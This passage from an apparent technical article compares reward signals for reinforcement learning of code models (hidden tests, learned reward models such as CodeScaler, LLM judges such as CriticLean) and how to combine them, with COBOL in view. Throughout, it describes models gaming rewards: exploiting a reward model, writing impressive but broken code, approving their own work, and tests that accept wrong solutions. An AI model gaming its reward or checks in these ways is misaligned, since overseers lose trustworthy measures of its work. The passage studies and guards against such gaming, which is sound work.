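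Results in the long-tail languages were mixed. The 9B model improved from 41% to 79% in Julia and from 20% to 50% in D, but only from 14% to 16% in Ada, and it fell from 30% to 27% in Racket. Yuki and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't know some of these languages well enough or doesn't follow the required format. The model may also have improved little in Ada because it had less to practise on. The researchers obtained working Ada versions of only 16% of the source programs, compared with 91% for JavaScript. They ran each experiment once, so changes as small as the one in Racket could be chance.

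The study does not compare its reward model with live test results, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using the model in place of tests. The final scores come from real tests, however, so exploiting the reward model cannot have produced the gains.

### The case for learned rewards

Tests can only reward code that someone can run, and most real code depends on other files or services, as Paul and colleagues point out. Tests of a program's output also miss qualities such as readability. For a COBOL program that needs IMS and a dozen copybooks, a score from a trained model may be the only practical signal.

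A learned reward can even beat the tests it came from. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler, a reward model, on pairs of Python programs, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. They then used it to train other models:

| Model | Before training | Tests as reward | CodeScaler as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0% | 37.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.8% | 39.1% | 43.4% |

The researchers think CodeScaler did better because its scores are more fine-grained. If all eight programs in a group fail a test, their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them, whereas a reward model can still rank them.

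Several precautions made the training more stable. Code that did not parse scored zero and all other code scored above zero, so the model could not gain by writing impressive but broken programs. Some training pairs included a solution to the wrong problem. The researchers also counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, which worked better than accepting programs that passed at least 70% of them.

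CodeScaler ranked a correct program above a faulty one 87.9% of the time, but on problems from the same collection that had supplied its training data. Evidence from other languages comes from choosing the best of eight programs, not from training. This table compares CodeScaler's choices with a single attempt by the coding model and with SkyworkRM's choices:

| Language | Single attempt | SkyworkRM | CodeScaler |
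|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| C++ | 28.0% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Java | 26.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| JavaScript | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Go | 21.4% | 24.4% | 25.0% |

CodeScaler helped in all five languages, but barely more than the general reward model that did so badly as a training reward. A reward model can therefore be good at choosing among eight programs and still fail as a reward. All five languages are mainstream. Zhu and colleagues explain the result by saying that a correct algorithm looks much the same in any of them, which is less convincing for COBOL file handling. A team would also need tested COBOL programs to train such a model.

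ReForm, the Lean translator by Chen and colleagues, gets a reward of 1 only if its translation compiles and CriticLean 14B, a judge trained for this task, finds that the translation means the same as the English. The model writes a translation, criticises it and tries again, all in one response. A second judge, Qwen3 235B, rewards accurate criticism so that the model does not simply approve its own work.

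To see whether the model had merely learned to please CriticLean, one can compare the judge's scores for the 8B version with those of other graders:

| Benchmark | CriticLean (used in training) | Qwen3 235B | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 92.2% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| ProofNet | 69.4% | 65.6% | 69.4% |

CriticLean's score is six points higher than the human graders' on miniF2F and identical on ProofNet, so there is little sign of serious exploitation. The comparison with human graders matters most because Qwen3 235B was also used in training. Under Qwen3 235B's grading, earlier fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning then added about three points on each benchmark. The human graders assessed only the finished model, so nobody knows how much of the three-point gain is real.

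ReForm had favourable conditions for using a judge. The model was already right most of the time, which left little room for a gap between its judged and actual accuracy, and CriticLean had been trained on the task it was grading. In earlier measurements, even good Lean judges made many mistakes, and a COBOL judge would probably make more.

Proofs can replace some judgments of meaning. *Re:Form* (2025), which is unrelated to ReForm, trains models to write specifications in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. A specification that guarantees almost nothing is easy to prove. The training therefore gives an extra reward, which doesn't require a judge, for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification known to be correct.

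### Combining the signals

How far a team can rely on each signal depends on what it can check independently:

| Signal | Reasonable use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or parser | Discarding invalid code before any other grading | Empty or meaningless programs that compile |
| Hidden tests | Main reward for code that can run alone | Faults that the tests do not reach |
| Reward model trained on test results | Replacing tests that are too slow to run each time, in languages where the team has checked its accuracy | New kinds of fault that appear during training |
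| Prompted judge | Filtering a fixed set of programs when the writer is fairly strong, or ranking programs that pass the other checks | Blind spots that training makes more common |

If a language has almost no tests, a team can start with methods that need no verdicts, such as further pre-training on public code, which helped in Gleam and MoonBit. This also makes a judge more useful later, because the model that writes the code starts with a higher success rate.

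Quick, reliable checks should come first, and a high score from the judge should never make up for failing one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are correct, and tests remove 80% of the 900 faulty ones. Of the 280 programs left, 36% are correct. If the judge then accepts 80% of the correct programs and 30% of the faulty ones, 60% of the accepted programs are correct, compared with 23% if the judge is used alone. In practice, the share may be lower than 60%, because faults that the tests miss may also be harder for the judge to find.

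Tests written by a model need checking too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to repair eight training tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. A judge marked seven as fixed by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one of the fixes. Some tests failed even on the correct solution, for reasons such as a wrong import.

The team also needs a set of tasks graded only by tests or experts. The judge should have no part in choosing these tasks, writing their reference solutions or removing cases that seem unclear, and the team should not tune the judge's prompt on them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune its prompt, but only 52% of the time on the full set of 54.

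For COBOL, the set should include file errors, restarts and amounts at the edge of a field, since a judge is likely to miss faults there. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the set can reveal a gap as large as the one Zhou found but not a small decline. The team should run the set at intervals during training and compare the results with the judge's pass rate on the same programs. If the judge's pass rate keeps rising while the independent results stay flat, the team should stop training and have an expert read the programs the judge has been accepting.
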